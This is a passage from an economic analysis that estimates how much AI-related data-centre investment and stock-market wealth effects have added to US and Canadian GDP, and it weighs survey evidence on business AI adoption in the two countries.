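| Furman | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Data centres and their equipment, above trend | Yes, at 75% | Level of GDP 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with shares |

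### From growth to the level of GDP

In the table, only Furman estimates the effect on the level of GDP. He compares the economy in the third quarter of 2026 with one in which the boom never happened.

He starts with spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them, which has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Some of this spending would have happened anyway, so he counts only the part above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which was 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes 75% of that part goes to imports, with import shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only 10% for construction. Subtracting those imports removes about one percentage point and leaves roughly 0.3% of GDP.

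Furman then feeds the spending into FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. In the model, higher incomes lead to more spending, which raises GDP further. The Fed responds to the stronger economy with higher interest rates, which hold back house building and other investment. These reactions seem to roughly cancel out, since the final effect on GDP is also about 0.3%. Unemployment in the model is about 0.1 percentage points lower.

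Furman's 0.3% is the total effect over roughly nine quarters, which averages about 0.13 points of growth a year. That is close to Goldman Sachs's estimate of 0.1 points.

If spending above trend levels off at 1.6% of GDP, where Furman expects it to be by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028. If that spending keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP each year, the gain would be about 0.7%. He stresses that this is one model and that the trade data suggest an import share above 75%, which would lower all these estimates.

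### The wealth effect

AI also affects GDP through the stock market. Investors expect large profits from AI and bid up technology shares. Households that own those shares become richer on paper and spend a little more. Some of the extra spending goes to imports, and the rest raises US production. The Fed may then offset part of the increase with higher interest rates.

Knightley makes a simple estimate of how much rising household wealth has added to spending. American households' financial assets rose by $33 trillion, from $109 trillion when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 to $142 trillion in mid-2026. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which comes to about $500 billion over three and a half years, or about $144 billion a year (0.44% of GDP).

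Economists usually assume that households spend the extra cents per dollar of wealth in every year that the wealth lasts. On that assumption, households were spending an extra $500 billion a year by mid-2026, about 1.5% of GDP, and the wealth effect added roughly 0.44 percentage points to growth in an average year.

The figure of 1.5 cents of spending per extra dollar of wealth is partly guesswork. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper which found that the top fifth of households by income spend about 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, while everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. The average was 2.6 cents up to 2020, and he chose a lower figure because the top fifth's share of wealth has grown since then. A bigger problem is that he attributes the whole $33 trillion to AI. According to Furman, seven companies at the centre of the buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value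 of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Counting only that share would reduce Knightley's estimate from 0.44 points to a little under 0.2.

Furman's simulation gives an even smaller effect. He estimates that AI construction and equipment have raised the level of GDP by 0.3%, and that the AI stock boom has added about as much again, for a total of 0.6%.

The wealth effect also lowers spending when share prices fall, as those tied to AI did sharply in autumn 2026. If households cut annual spending by 1.5 to 2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, each $1 trillion of lost wealth would eventually lower spending by $15 billion to $20 billion a year, or about 0.05% of GDP. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that if share prices fell from 40 times earnings to 30, households would lose about $10 trillion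 and cut spending by about $200 billion, roughly 0.65% of GDP. He adds that this could take more than a year, and that AI-related companies account for only 50% to 60% of the rise in share prices since 2022.

Share prices don't have to fall far to slow GDP growth. Rising wealth increases household spending, so if wealth merely stops rising, its contribution to growth disappears. In August, Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) considered a drop of about 7% in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between June and December. That would leave households' real wealth flat for the year and take about two-thirds of a percentage point off GDP growth.

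Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, while the saving rate rose from 3.6% to 4.1%. This is consistent with a fading wealth effect, but households usually adjust slowly, inflation was also rising, and one month of data is too little to support a conclusion.

A fall in share prices could also slow data-centre construction, if companies find it harder to raise money. Economists quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed about a third of growth in late 2025 to AI investment and technology shares together, and warned that both could shrink at once if investors lost confidence. In Furman's model, the end of the data-centre boom and the loss of all the AI stock gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. This would be well short of a recession, partly because server imports would fall sharply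 along with spending on servers.

### What growth would have been without AI

Subtracting imports shows how much of the spending went to American producers, but not what those producers would have done otherwise. If they would have been idle, the net figures understate AI's contribution to GDP, because they leave out what the builders and engineers bought with their wages. If they would have been busy with other projects, the net figures overstate it.

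Weak investment outside AI is some evidence that resources were idle. Nir estimates that US fixed investment, which rose 2.6% in the fourth quarter of 2025, would have fallen 1.3% without AI. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology fell year over year for six quarters in a row, up to early 2026. Furman reports that private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

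Nir's comparison is a weaker guide to AI's effect on GDP than it may seem, however. Without the AI boom, investment would have been lower, but so would imports, so GDP would have been lower only by the difference. AI may also have caused some of the weakness elsewhere. Knightley thinks the technology boom has "effectively cannibalised" other business investment.

Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) describes how this can happen. Businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, so other buyers pay more. Many economists also blame AI spending for most of the one-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government bonds over the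 past year. Baker is not sure they are right, because investors may instead expect the Fed to keep its own rates higher.

AI can't be responsible for all of the weakness. Knightley attributes the housing slump to mortgage rates and to high prices left over from the pandemic. He adds that technology-sector construction outside data centres fell as a 2022 subsidy programme for chip factories wound down. Baker mentions the deportation of many construction workers. Nobody has a good estimate of AI's share of the weakness. In 2025 Furman guessed, "in very rough terms", that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced other growth worth about half of what AI contributed.

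The argument that the resources would otherwise have gone elsewhere is stronger in 2026 because the economy has little slack. Furman notes that the Fed already considered it to be at full employment, with inflation above target. In these conditions, more demand for data centres mostly draws workers and money away from other uses, or leads the Fed to raise interest rates until it does. Morningstar raises the possibility that monetary policy offsets AI's contribution, so that the main result is higher interest rates and GDP growth is no higher than before. Furman's 0.3% estimate already allows for a partial response by the Fed, which is a good reason to prefer it to an estimate that simply subtracts imports.

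### The size of the gain

Nearly all of this gain comes from spending. Federal Reserve economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, but that the trends have been fairly steady over time. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain only "if you squint", and leaves it out of his estimate.

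AI has therefore added about 0.3% to US GDP through building, or about $100 billion a year, and perhaps as much again through share prices. This is the advantage that Canada is said to lack. Together, the two effects have added roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year to US growth since mid-2024. Even the 0.7 points that Knightley attributes to technology investment is small compared with the gap in labour productivity growth between the two countries, which was about two percentage points in 2025. A gain of 0.3% to 0.6% would be worth having in Canada, but the Canadian economy grew by 0.5% in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

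## What AI investment has added in Canada

After imports are subtracted, AI investment has probably added between 0.01% and 0.07% to Canada's GDP, compared with Furman's estimate of about 0.3% for the United States. The Canadian range is a rough calculation from Statistics Canada data that relies on several assumptions and covers only equipment and construction. Canada may have gained a little more through exports and share prices, and it may have lost something by paying foreign companies for AI services.

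### A late start

Canadian businesses largely missed the 2025 surge in computer spending. Desjardins (2026) attributes about 5% of Canada's GDP growth that year to investment in IT equipment and software, compared with nearly 30% in the United States. That investment contributed about 0.1 percentage points of Canada's 1.7% growth and 0.6 points of the United States' 2.2%. Both figures are gross contributions and cover all IT, not just AI, and the Canadian figure also includes audio and video equipment. AI's net contribution in Canada that year was therefore probably well below 0.1 points.

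Canadian and American businesses spent fairly similar shares of GDP on computers in 2024. American businesses invested US$179 billion that year, about 0.6% of GDP, and US$271 billion in 2025, about 0.9%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). Canadian businesses invested about C$12.2 billion in 2024, or 0.5% of GDP, according to the Statistics Canada series in DBnomics' *Business gross fixed capital formation* (2025). The Canadian figure is in 2017 prices, so the comparison is approximate. The gap in software investment is much older. By 2025, software investment had reached 4.6 times its 2007 level in the United States but only 1.8 times in Canada, according to TD Economics.

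TD Economics also compares private AI investment per worker. With the United States at 100, Canada scores 20.3, almost the same as the United Kingdom and well ahead of France (13.1) and Germany (7.2). Israel comes second, at 46. By this measure the United States is the exception, and Canada is not unusually weak. Such rankings often count money invested in AI companies, which enters GDP only when the companies spend it on something produced in the country. Still, if Canada's gain from building, as a share of GDP, were also about a fifth of the US gain, it would be about 0.06% of GDP.

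Canadian spending on computers rose 19.6% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the Canadian Construction Association's *Economic Report Spring 2026* (2026). Jean-Jacobs (2026), in *Canada*, gave the same increase as an annualized rate of 104.7% and called it a record not seen since 1991. She thought the jump might reflect faster AI adoption, since software spending also rose, though by only 0.7%. In the second quarter of 2026, investment in computers rose 16.7%. Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, second quarter 2026* (2026) attributes this mainly to imported processors, notably the types that data centres use. Most of Canada's growth in hardware spending came too late to affect Desjardins' 5% figure.

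### From gross to net

Servers are the largest expense in a data centre, so business investment in computers is a reasonable place to start. The table shows this investment from late 2024 to the middle of 2026. The figures rest on two assumptions: computer spending fell by about 8% in the middle of 2025, as overall spending on machinery and equipment did, and it did not change in the first quarter of 2025 or 2026.

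| Quarter | Change | Investment in computers, C$ billion a year in 2017 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | | 12.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −8% (assumed) | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +19.6% | 13.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +16.7% | 15.7 |

The increase over the whole period was C$3.4 billion a year. Canada's real GDP was C$2,501 billion in early 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, first quarter 2026* (2026), so the gross contribution was about 0.14% of GDP over six quarters. This estimate is too high because it counts every additional computer as AI equipment.

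Nearly all of that money went abroad. Statistics Canada's *Imports of computers and computer peripherals* puts imports at about C$17.1 billion in 2024, more than Canadian businesses invested in computers that year, though households and governments buy computers too. If imports made up 90% of the additional spending, roughly Furman's figure for computers in the United States, the net contribution was C$0.3 billion, or 0.014% of GDP, and if they made up all of it, the net contribution was zero.

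Import data provide a rough check. Canada imported an average of C$1.54 billion of computers a month in the first quarter of 2025. In the first four months of 2026, computer imports were 24.7% higher than a year earlier (Statistics Canada, 2026). An increase of that size would add about C$4.6 billion a year to imports, or 0.14% of GDP at current prices, which would cancel the gross contribution.

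The two calculations match closely partly by chance, since they cover different periods and buyers, and the import figures include price increases, which real investment excludes. According to Desjardins, memory prices rose by more than 600% between late August 2025 and April 2026, and import prices for computers and semiconductors also rose quickly in both countries. Some of the 24.7% therefore came from Canadians paying more for the same machines.

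Ignoring imports can make AI look far more important to Canada's growth than it is. In the second quarter of 2026, the rise in computer investment was worth about 0.09 percentage points of growth. Statistics Canada's *Contributions to percentage change in real gross domestic product* initially put total growth that quarter at 0.82 points, of which investment of all kinds contributed 0.29. Before imports are subtracted, computers therefore accounted for 11% of growth and nearly a third of the contribution from investment, but hardly any of the money paid for Canadian production.

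### What Canada is building

Spending on construction, wiring and cooling keeps more money in Canada than spending on servers does. Statistics Canada's releases for the first half of 2026 don't separate data centres from other non-residential buildings, but a cost breakdown from Carpinelli and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In their American example, servers account for 67% of the cost of a data centre, while electrical systems, cooling and the building together account for 25%. If C$3.4 billion of additional servers went into Canadian data centres with the same proportions, about C$1.3 billion would have gone on electrical systems, cooling and buildings, or 0.05% of GDP.

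The upper end of the range, 0.07%, assumes that Canadian firms supplied all of this and also earned a tenth of the spending on computers. The lower end, 0.01%, assumes that Canada imported all the servers, cooling and electrical equipment and supplied only the building. The true figure is probably between the two, because even imported cooling equipment needs local fitters to install it.

The official construction figures make a much larger number unlikely. Investment in non-residential buildings grew by 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, while spending on engineering structures, such as pipelines and power lines, fell by 4.6%. Together with the total for all structures, these rates imply that buildings made up about 30% of the C$133 billion a year businesses were spending on structures. The growth in buildings was therefore worth about C$0.8 billion, or 0.03% of GDP. Data-centre construction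 could have grown by more than this only if spending on other buildings, such as offices, shops or factories, fell.

A data centre that a company has announced but not started building adds almost nothing to GDP beyond some design and planning work. Imports of processors are much better evidence of construction. Canada's computer imports reached a record in April 2026 because of processors from Ireland for data centres. They rose another 59.0% in June, mainly because of similar processors from the United States, according to Statistics Canada (2026). Desjardins notes that imports fell in nine of eleven product categories in June, but the processors were enough to raise total imports. The June increase may reflect a few large deliveries, so it does not establish a trend.

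In a Statistics Canada survey reported in February, businesses, governments and institutions expected to spend 5.9% more on non-residential buildings and structures in 2026 but 0.6% less on machinery and equipment (investingLive, 2026). Natural resource projects accounted for much of the planned increase. The survey excludes software (Statistics Canada, 2026), and the jump in computer spending a few months later shows that spending plans can miss a sudden order for servers. The plans still suggest that AI was a small part of what Canadian organizations intended to build.

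To match the American gain of 0.3% of GDP, AI investment in Canada would have to make a net contribution of about C$10 billion a year. If three-quarters of the spending went to imports, as Furman assumes for the United States, Canada would have to spend an additional C$40 billion a year on data centres, more than twice what it spent on imported computers of every kind in 2024. With the same import share, a C$10 billion project built over five years would add C$0.5 billion a year, or 0.015% of GDP, during construction, whether its owner was Canadian or foreign.

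TD Economics counts fewer than 500 data centres in Canada, compared with more than 5,000 in the United States. Canada has about an eighth of the American population, so the difference per person is modest, but these counts don't reflect size, and a small server room counts the same as an enormous AI campus. TD also describes Canada as a net importer of computing capacity, so some of the computing that Canadians pay for adds to another country's GDP. Desjardins sees a strong case for building more data centres in Canada, which has a cold climate and relatively cheap electricity, especially in Quebec. However, Quebec has sought to double the electricity rate for data centres that use more than 5 megawatts.

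### How the US boom reaches Canada

Canada could gain from American AI spending without building data centres itself. Canadian firms can sell equipment, metals or energy to data centre builders, Canadian households can own shares in American technology companies, and a richer United States can buy more Canadian goods and services.

In a retrospective on 2025, Scotiabank economists examined why the year differed so much from their forecasts. They started from their October 2024 forecast, which left out new tariffs and most of the AI boom, and used a model to add the effects of each. They had forecast growth of 2.1% in Canada and 1.8% in the United States, but in the retrospective they estimated it at 1.6% in Canada and 2.1% in the United States. They estimate that tariffs lowered GDP by about 0.6% in Canada and 0.3% in the United States, and that uncertainty about trade policy lowered it by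 another 0.3% in Canada and 0.2% in the United States.

Scotiabank's economists conclude that the AI boom raised GDP in both countries, but that the effect in Canada was "considerably smaller" because its technology sector is modest. Their other figures give some idea of the possible size. Subtracting the trade effects from the original forecasts gives growth of about 1.2% in Canada and 1.3% in the United States. Actual growth was 0.4 percentage points higher in Canada and 0.8 points higher in the United States. Canada's 0.4 points also include the effects of everything else that went better than expected, such as interest rate cuts that were slightly larger than the model implied. The subtraction is also crude, because the trade estimates are for the level of GDP and some of the damage may have come too late to affect average growth in 2025.

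US demand was stronger than Scotiabank's model could explain, and the bank's economists attribute the excess to AI investment partly because other causes would have lifted Canada as well. This reasoning assumes that AI investment had only a modest direct effect in Canada, so it can't also show that the effect was modest. Their evidence on exports is more useful. Canadian exports did worse in 2025 than tariffs alone could explain, even though the US economy beat expectations. Scotiabank attributes this to AI investment driving much of US growth, since Canadian exporters sell little that goes into that investment.

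Canada's goods exports are worth about 22% of its GDP, and the United States buys roughly 70% of them. If AI raised US demand for Canadian goods by 0.6%, in line with Furman's estimate for US GDP including the stock market, the additional exports would be worth about 0.09% of Canada's GDP. This is a rough upper limit on the gain from general US demand, because some of the export revenue would pay for imported parts. Scotiabank's finding that spillovers were muted suggests that the actual gain was smaller still. The boom could also reduce some Canadian exports, for example if higher American interest rates hold back house building and therefore demand for lumber.

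Canada's recent boom in metal and energy exports has been most notable in oil and gold, which have little to do with AI. *Canada Trade Surplus Widens With Rise in Oil, Gold Exports* (Morningstar, 2026) attributes the record goods exports of September 2026 to high oil prices and American purchases of unwrought gold. Scotiabank (2026) reported that gold was also behind most of the increase in June. Oil mostly powers vehicles, and although electronics makers use some gold, investors and central banks buy far more. AI could raise demand for other Canadian exports, because data centres use plenty of copper, aluminium and electricity, and American gas-fired power stations can burn Canadian gas.

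Xinhua's *Canada's trade surplus widens in September* (2026) reports that Canadian exports excluding energy, metals and minerals fell by 5.6% that month. The volume of all exports fell by 4% even as their value rose. A higher oil price makes Canadians richer, but real GDP measures how much oil is produced, not its price. So even if AI had raised the prices of Canadian commodities, real GDP would have risen only to the extent that producers responded by extracting more.

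Canada's machinery exports are a slightly better candidate for a gain from AI investment. Statistics Canada reports that exports of industrial machinery and equipment rose in the second quarter of 2026, although cars and light trucks, up 27.0%, led the increase in exports. Some of the machinery may have gone to American data centres or the power plants that supply them, but it could just as easily have gone to mines or food factories.

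In Scotiabank's account, the AI boom affects the economy mainly through share prices, and Canadian households clearly get some of this benefit. Many own American technology shares directly or through pension and mutual funds. If AI made those holdings worth C$100 billion more, and households spent 1.5 to 2 cents of each additional dollar per year, consumption would rise by C$1.5 billion to C$2 billion. That is about 0.05% of Canada's GDP before subtracting imports. The holdings would have to gain several times as much to produce the 0.3% that Furman attributes to AI shares in the United States.

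Some Canadian data are consistent with such an effect. Spending on mutual funds and other investment services led the growth in household consumption in the second quarter of 2026, when share prices were rising. Households also saved 3.0% of their disposable income in the third quarter, down from 5.5% at the end of 2024. But people also save less when their bills rise faster than their incomes. In the third quarter, disposable income rose by only 0.3% while household spending rose by 1.1% before adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Canada's Q3 GDP Rises 0.5% as Domestic Demand Offsets Trade Drag* (2026). Canadian share prices also depend heavily on banks, oil and gold, so a rise in the Toronto market does not necessarily reflect an AI boom.

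### Zero or a small gain?

Canada's GDP figures are far too imprecise to distinguish a net effect of 0.05% from zero. In August 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *Economy grew 3.3 per cent annualized in Q2* (2026) reported the first estimate of second-quarter growth. By the end of November, Statistics Canada had raised the quarterly figure from 0.8% to 1.0%, bringing the annualized rate to 4.1%. That revision was worth about C$5 billion a year in 2017 prices, which is more than the entire C$3.4 billion increase in computer investment and three times the top of the range for AI's net contribution.

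Even before revisions, the GDP accounts contain an error about as large as AI's effect on growth. Statistics Canada calculates GDP once from incomes and once from spending, and the two totals never match perfectly. It records the difference as a statistical discrepancy, which took 0.043 percentage points off growth in the first quarter of 2026. Changes in inventories took 1.2 points off growth in the second quarter, so a modest error in measuring inventories could also be larger than AI's effect.

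This imprecision makes it impossible to find AI's effect by comparing total GDP with a forecast, so Scotiabank's 0.4 points can't settle the question. It matters less for an estimate built up from spending on servers and buildings, because a mistake in counting gold or car exports changes the GDP figure but not the figure for server spending. Errors in counting servers also tend to cancel out in the net figure. Statistics Canada compares investment in machinery with imports of goods such as computers and adjusts the figures when they are inconsistent, so a server missing from investment may well be missing from imports too.

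Revisions to equipment spending can change the gross contribution, because some of the equipment added to the second-quarter figures may have been servers. Equipment spending fell in the third quarter, but Statistics Canada reports that imports of electronic and electrical equipment rose, so the drop does not mean that firms stopped buying servers. Imports of aircraft, engines and parts fell, so aircraft may explain more of the drop than computers do. If firms installed even more servers that quarter, the gross contribution is now higher than 0.14%, while the net contribution has barely changed.

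The estimate's largest omission is spending on AI services from abroad, which lowers Canada's GDP if firms get nothing useful in return. About C$2 billion a year of wasted spending would cancel out the most optimistic figure for building, 0.07% of GDP. Canada's imports of services hardly changed in the first quarter of 2026, at about C$179 billion a year in 2017 prices. But Canadians were travelling abroad less, and the drop in travel spending could easily have hidden an extra C$2 billion of AI subscriptions.

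## Whether slower adoption explains Canada's result

Slower adoption explains little of the difference between Canada and the United States. In official surveys from spring 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses and 19.8% of American ones said they used AI, but the questions were too different to show which country was ahead. Even a real gap would not matter much yet, because most of the measured US gain comes from building data centres and from share prices, which don't depend on how many Canadian firms use AI.

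### What counts as adoption

Adoption is the share of businesses that say they use AI, so it depends on what a survey counts as use. An accounting firm has tried AI if an employee once asked a chatbot to draft an email. It uses AI to deliver its service if AI software sorts clients' receipts every week. It has rebuilt its work around AI if AI drafts every tax return, and the firm has retrained its staff to check the drafts and taken on twice as many clients. A survey could count the firm as an AI user in all three cases, though the email added almost nothing to GDP.

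Estimates of how many Canadian businesses use AI vary widely. In *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons*, a critique of the federal government's figures, law professor Michael Geist (2026) reports that 45% of businesses told the Canadian Federation of Independent Business that they use generative AI at least occasionally, and that 93% of business leaders told KPMG that their organizations use AI in some form. Statistics Canada's figure of 19.2% is lower because the agency asks whether businesses use AI to produce goods or deliver services, which may leave out occasional use and experiments.

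Nobody has a good figure for how many firms have reorganized their work around AI. The nearest official figure is in Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), which reports that 44.4% of businesses using AI had changed their training or staffing practices because of it. That is about 8.5% of all businesses, and some of them probably only ran a training course.

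It also matters whether a survey counts firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be roughly right, because most firms are small but most people work for large ones, where AI is more common.

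### AI use in Canadian business

Each spring since 2024, Statistics Canada has asked businesses about their use of AI "in producing goods or delivering services over the last 12 months". The share that had used it was 6.1% in 2024, 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026.

An older figure of about 3% is not part of this series. In her May 2026 speech *AI is knocking*, Bank of Canada External Deputy Governor Michelle Alexopoulos said the share of businesses using AI had quadrupled from about 3% in 2022 to around 12% in 2025. The earlier number, 3.1%, comes from Statistics Canada's *Survey of Advanced Technology, 2022* (2023), which asked about 50 technologies, including robotics and waste reduction, and covered a population of only about 170,000 enterprises. Another Statistics Canada survey found that 7% of businesses with five or more employees used AI in 2023, according to Insurance Portal's *Artificial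 intelligence usage increases among Canadian businesses*. AI use has clearly grown, but some of the fourfold increase may come from switching surveys.

People still cite Canada's 12% figure from spring 2025. Wyonch uses it, and Geist points out that Prime Minister Mark Carney used it to launch the national AI strategy in June 2026. This may be one reason Canada looks slow. Comparing it with the American 18% from the end of 2025 gives a six-point gap, but the two figures come from different times of year and different questions.

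AI use varies far more between industries than it seems to between the two countries. In 2025, 1.5% of businesses in accommodation and food services used AI, compared with 31.7% in finance and insurance. By 2026, finance and insurance had reached 40.4%, and information and cultural industries led with 42.3%. The lowest rates that year were in agriculture, forestry and fishing (4.5%), wholesale trade (7.9%) and construction (9.2%). Since accommodation and food services were no longer among the bottom three, their reported rate must have risen from 1.5% to at least 9.2% in a year. The jump more likely reflects noise in the figures for single industries than very rapid adoption.

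Large businesses use AI more than small ones, but use doesn't rise steadily with size. The rate was 27.8% among businesses with 100 or more employees and 19.9% among those with one to four. Both groups were above the national average, the smallest businesses only slightly, so those in between must have been below it. Geist argues that including very small businesses lowers Canada's rate in comparisons with Europe, where the surveys cover only businesses with ten or more employees. The 2026 figures don't support that argument, although he is right that the surveys are hard to compare.

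In summer 2026, 52.7% of Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada that they had no plans to use AI in the next 12 months. HRD's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* (2026) reports that this was down from 66.7% a year earlier, while the share with plans rose from 14.5% to 25.2%. Among businesses without plans, 79.1% said AI was not relevant to what they produce, and only 9.9% mentioned a lack of knowledge about it. About 42% of all businesses therefore had no plans to use AI and considered it irrelevant to what they produce. Some may be underestimating its relevance, but that judgment may well be correct for a business such as a roofing company with four employees.

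As in Canada, many businesses in the United States have no plans to use AI. Over the winter and spring, between 20% and 23% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rest either did not expect to use it or did not know.

### The comparison with the United States

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and one round ended on 3 May 2026, within the period when Statistics Canada was collecting its answers. The timing matches well, but little else does:

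| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| Purpose | Producing goods or delivering services | Any business function |
| Period asked about | Previous 12 months | Previous two weeks |
| Businesses covered | Those with employees, including farms | Those with employees, excluding farms |
| Responses | 9,251 | About 20,000 in a typical round |
| Information industries | 42.3% | 39.7% |
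| Finance and insurance | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Larger businesses | 27.8% (100 or more employees) | 32% (100 to 249), 37% (250 or more) |

The difference of 0.6 percentage points between the national rates is too small to be meaningful by itself, because even a simple random sample of 9,251 businesses would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Leaving out agriculture, forestry and fishing would raise Canada's rate only slightly, to about 20% if they made up 5% of Canadian businesses.

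The wording of the question matters far more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", much as Statistics Canada does. It then broadened the question to any business function, including marketing, hiring and bookkeeping. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 18%. Allen finds that the change raised the rate by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services. The increase in professional services was presumably smaller because AI was already part of what many consultants and programmers sold.

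If the broader wording had the same effect in May, only about 11% of American businesses would have said yes to the old question. That makes Canada look well ahead, but Canadian businesses were reporting on a whole year and American ones on two weeks. The countries would be level if about two in five American businesses that used AI in production during the year had not used it in the latest two weeks. That share seems rather high, since most workers who use generative AI use it weekly. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used it in their jobs, and 35% had done so in the previous week. But the same may not be true of firms, since a small one might easily use AI for one project and then stop. The surveys can't establish that Canada is ahead, but they give even less support to the claim that it is behind.

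If Canada has a shortfall, it is most likely among large firms. The American rate for businesses with 100 or more employees, weighted by the number of firms in each size group, was about 34%, six points above the Canadian rate. That gap could matter for GDP because large firms produce so much of it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that the 18% of American firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment. But the wording of the survey question may explain the entire gap. Under the old question, even the largest American firms had reached only about 13% by September 2025, according to a chart of Census data in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

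The latest American figure is higher, with 24.6% of businesses using AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Canada has no autumn figure. If use there kept growing by 7 percentage points a year, it would have reached about 22% by then, but that is only an extrapolation. Statistics Canada has ended the survey and will not publish business figures from its replacement, TechStat, until 2027.

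### The RSM and BDO surveys

A survey by the accounting and consulting firm RSM suggests that Canadian firms already using AI spend less on it and have integrated it less fully than American firms. RSM surveyed managers at mid-sized companies in both countries in March 2026. Digital Journal's *Canada is investing in AI but trailing the US on returns* (2026) reports that 41% of the Canadians planned to invest $1 million or more in AI this year, compared with 62% of the Americans. RSM Canada's *Canadian businesses satisfied with AI, but limited enterprise adoption persists* (2026) reports that Canadians were also less likely to say that AI was fully integrated into their core operations (29% against 38%) or to expect higher AI spending next year (69% against 87%).

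These gaps are too large to be sampling error, even though only 203 of the 1,030 respondents were Canadian. But RSM (2026) included American companies with annual revenue of up to $10 billion and Canadian ones only up to $1 billion. $1 million is 0.01% of revenue for a $10 billion company and 1% for a $100 million company, so larger companies will more often spend over $1 million on AI, even if they are no keener on it. Comparing AI spending as a share of revenue would be much more informative.

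RSM also surveyed only companies already using AI, so its results do not measure how many companies use it. They may still show a real difference in how extensively companies use it. The gap in full integration is harder to dismiss than the gap in spending because it does not depend on a dollar threshold, but big companies may have gone further with AI in both countries. Each manager also had to judge what "fully integrated" meant.

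BDO, another accounting firm, surveyed 520 Canadians in spring 2026. According to BDO Canada's *Nearly half of Canadian business leaders stuck in AI experimentation*, 46% were experimenting with AI without a meaningful return, while 18% were embedding it in workflows and operations. But BDO did not survey Americans, so its figures can't show that Canada is behind the United States. Most firms also report no gain so far in Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' survey of executives in four other countries, discussed below.

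The BDO sample is weak as well. The respondents belonged to an online panel and described themselves as senior business leaders, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI not yielding meaningful return for nearly half of business leaders* (2026). An industry body for polling says such surveys cannot be given a margin of error because they do not sample the population at random. BDO and RSM both sell advice on adopting AI, so some caution is warranted when their surveys find that companies need it. The official surveys are larger, use random samples and include businesses with no interest in AI, so they deserve more weight.

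### Why a high adoption rate may not help

The epidemiologist Raywat Deonandan goes further and argues that adoption is the wrong thing to measure. In the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026), a response to the federal adoption target, Deonandan treats adoption as an input. Counting the firms that use AI does not show whether they produce more.

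A country where fewer firms use AI can still gain more from it. Suppose two countries each have 100 firms of equal size. In one, 60 firms use AI to write emails and each produces 0.1% more as a result, which raises GDP by 0.06%. In the other, 10 firms rebuild their work around AI and each produces 10% more, which raises GDP by 1%, almost 17 times as much.

Firms that adopt AI often use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that among American firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Adopting AI only adds costs for a firm that has no good use for it. If a Canadian firm pays a foreign supplier for an AI service that doesn't raise its output, Canada's adoption rate goes up and its GDP goes down.

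Adoption rates are still worth collecting because the differences between industries show where gains might appear first. But two countries with the same adoption rate can get very different results, so we couldn't use a gap of a few percentage points between Canada and the United States, even if perfectly measured, to calculate how much GDP Canada had missed.

### Use or construction

Slower adoption can explain Canada's result only if American firms are already getting a benefit from AI that Canadian firms are missing, and there is little sign of this. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

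Building has added about 0.3% to US GDP and between 0.01% and 0.07% to Canada's, a difference of about a quarter of a percent. If AI users accounted for 5 percentage points more of the economy in the United States than in Canada, AI would have to raise value added at those additional firms by an average of 5% to create a difference of the same size. Yet if all the executives who reported an effect on productivity worked at firms that use AI, only about one user in seven had noticed any effect, so the firms that did benefit would need gains of about 35% to produce that average. With a gap of 20 points, an average gain of 1.25% would be enough, but none of the official figures suggests a gap that large.

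The construction explanation does not depend on such assumptions. Building a data centre in Virginia adds to US GDP whether its future customers are in Ohio, Ontario or Japan. Gains in technology shares go to the shareholders, wherever the customers are. Even if every Canadian business had started using AI in 2024, the construction in Virginia would still have counted towards US GDP.

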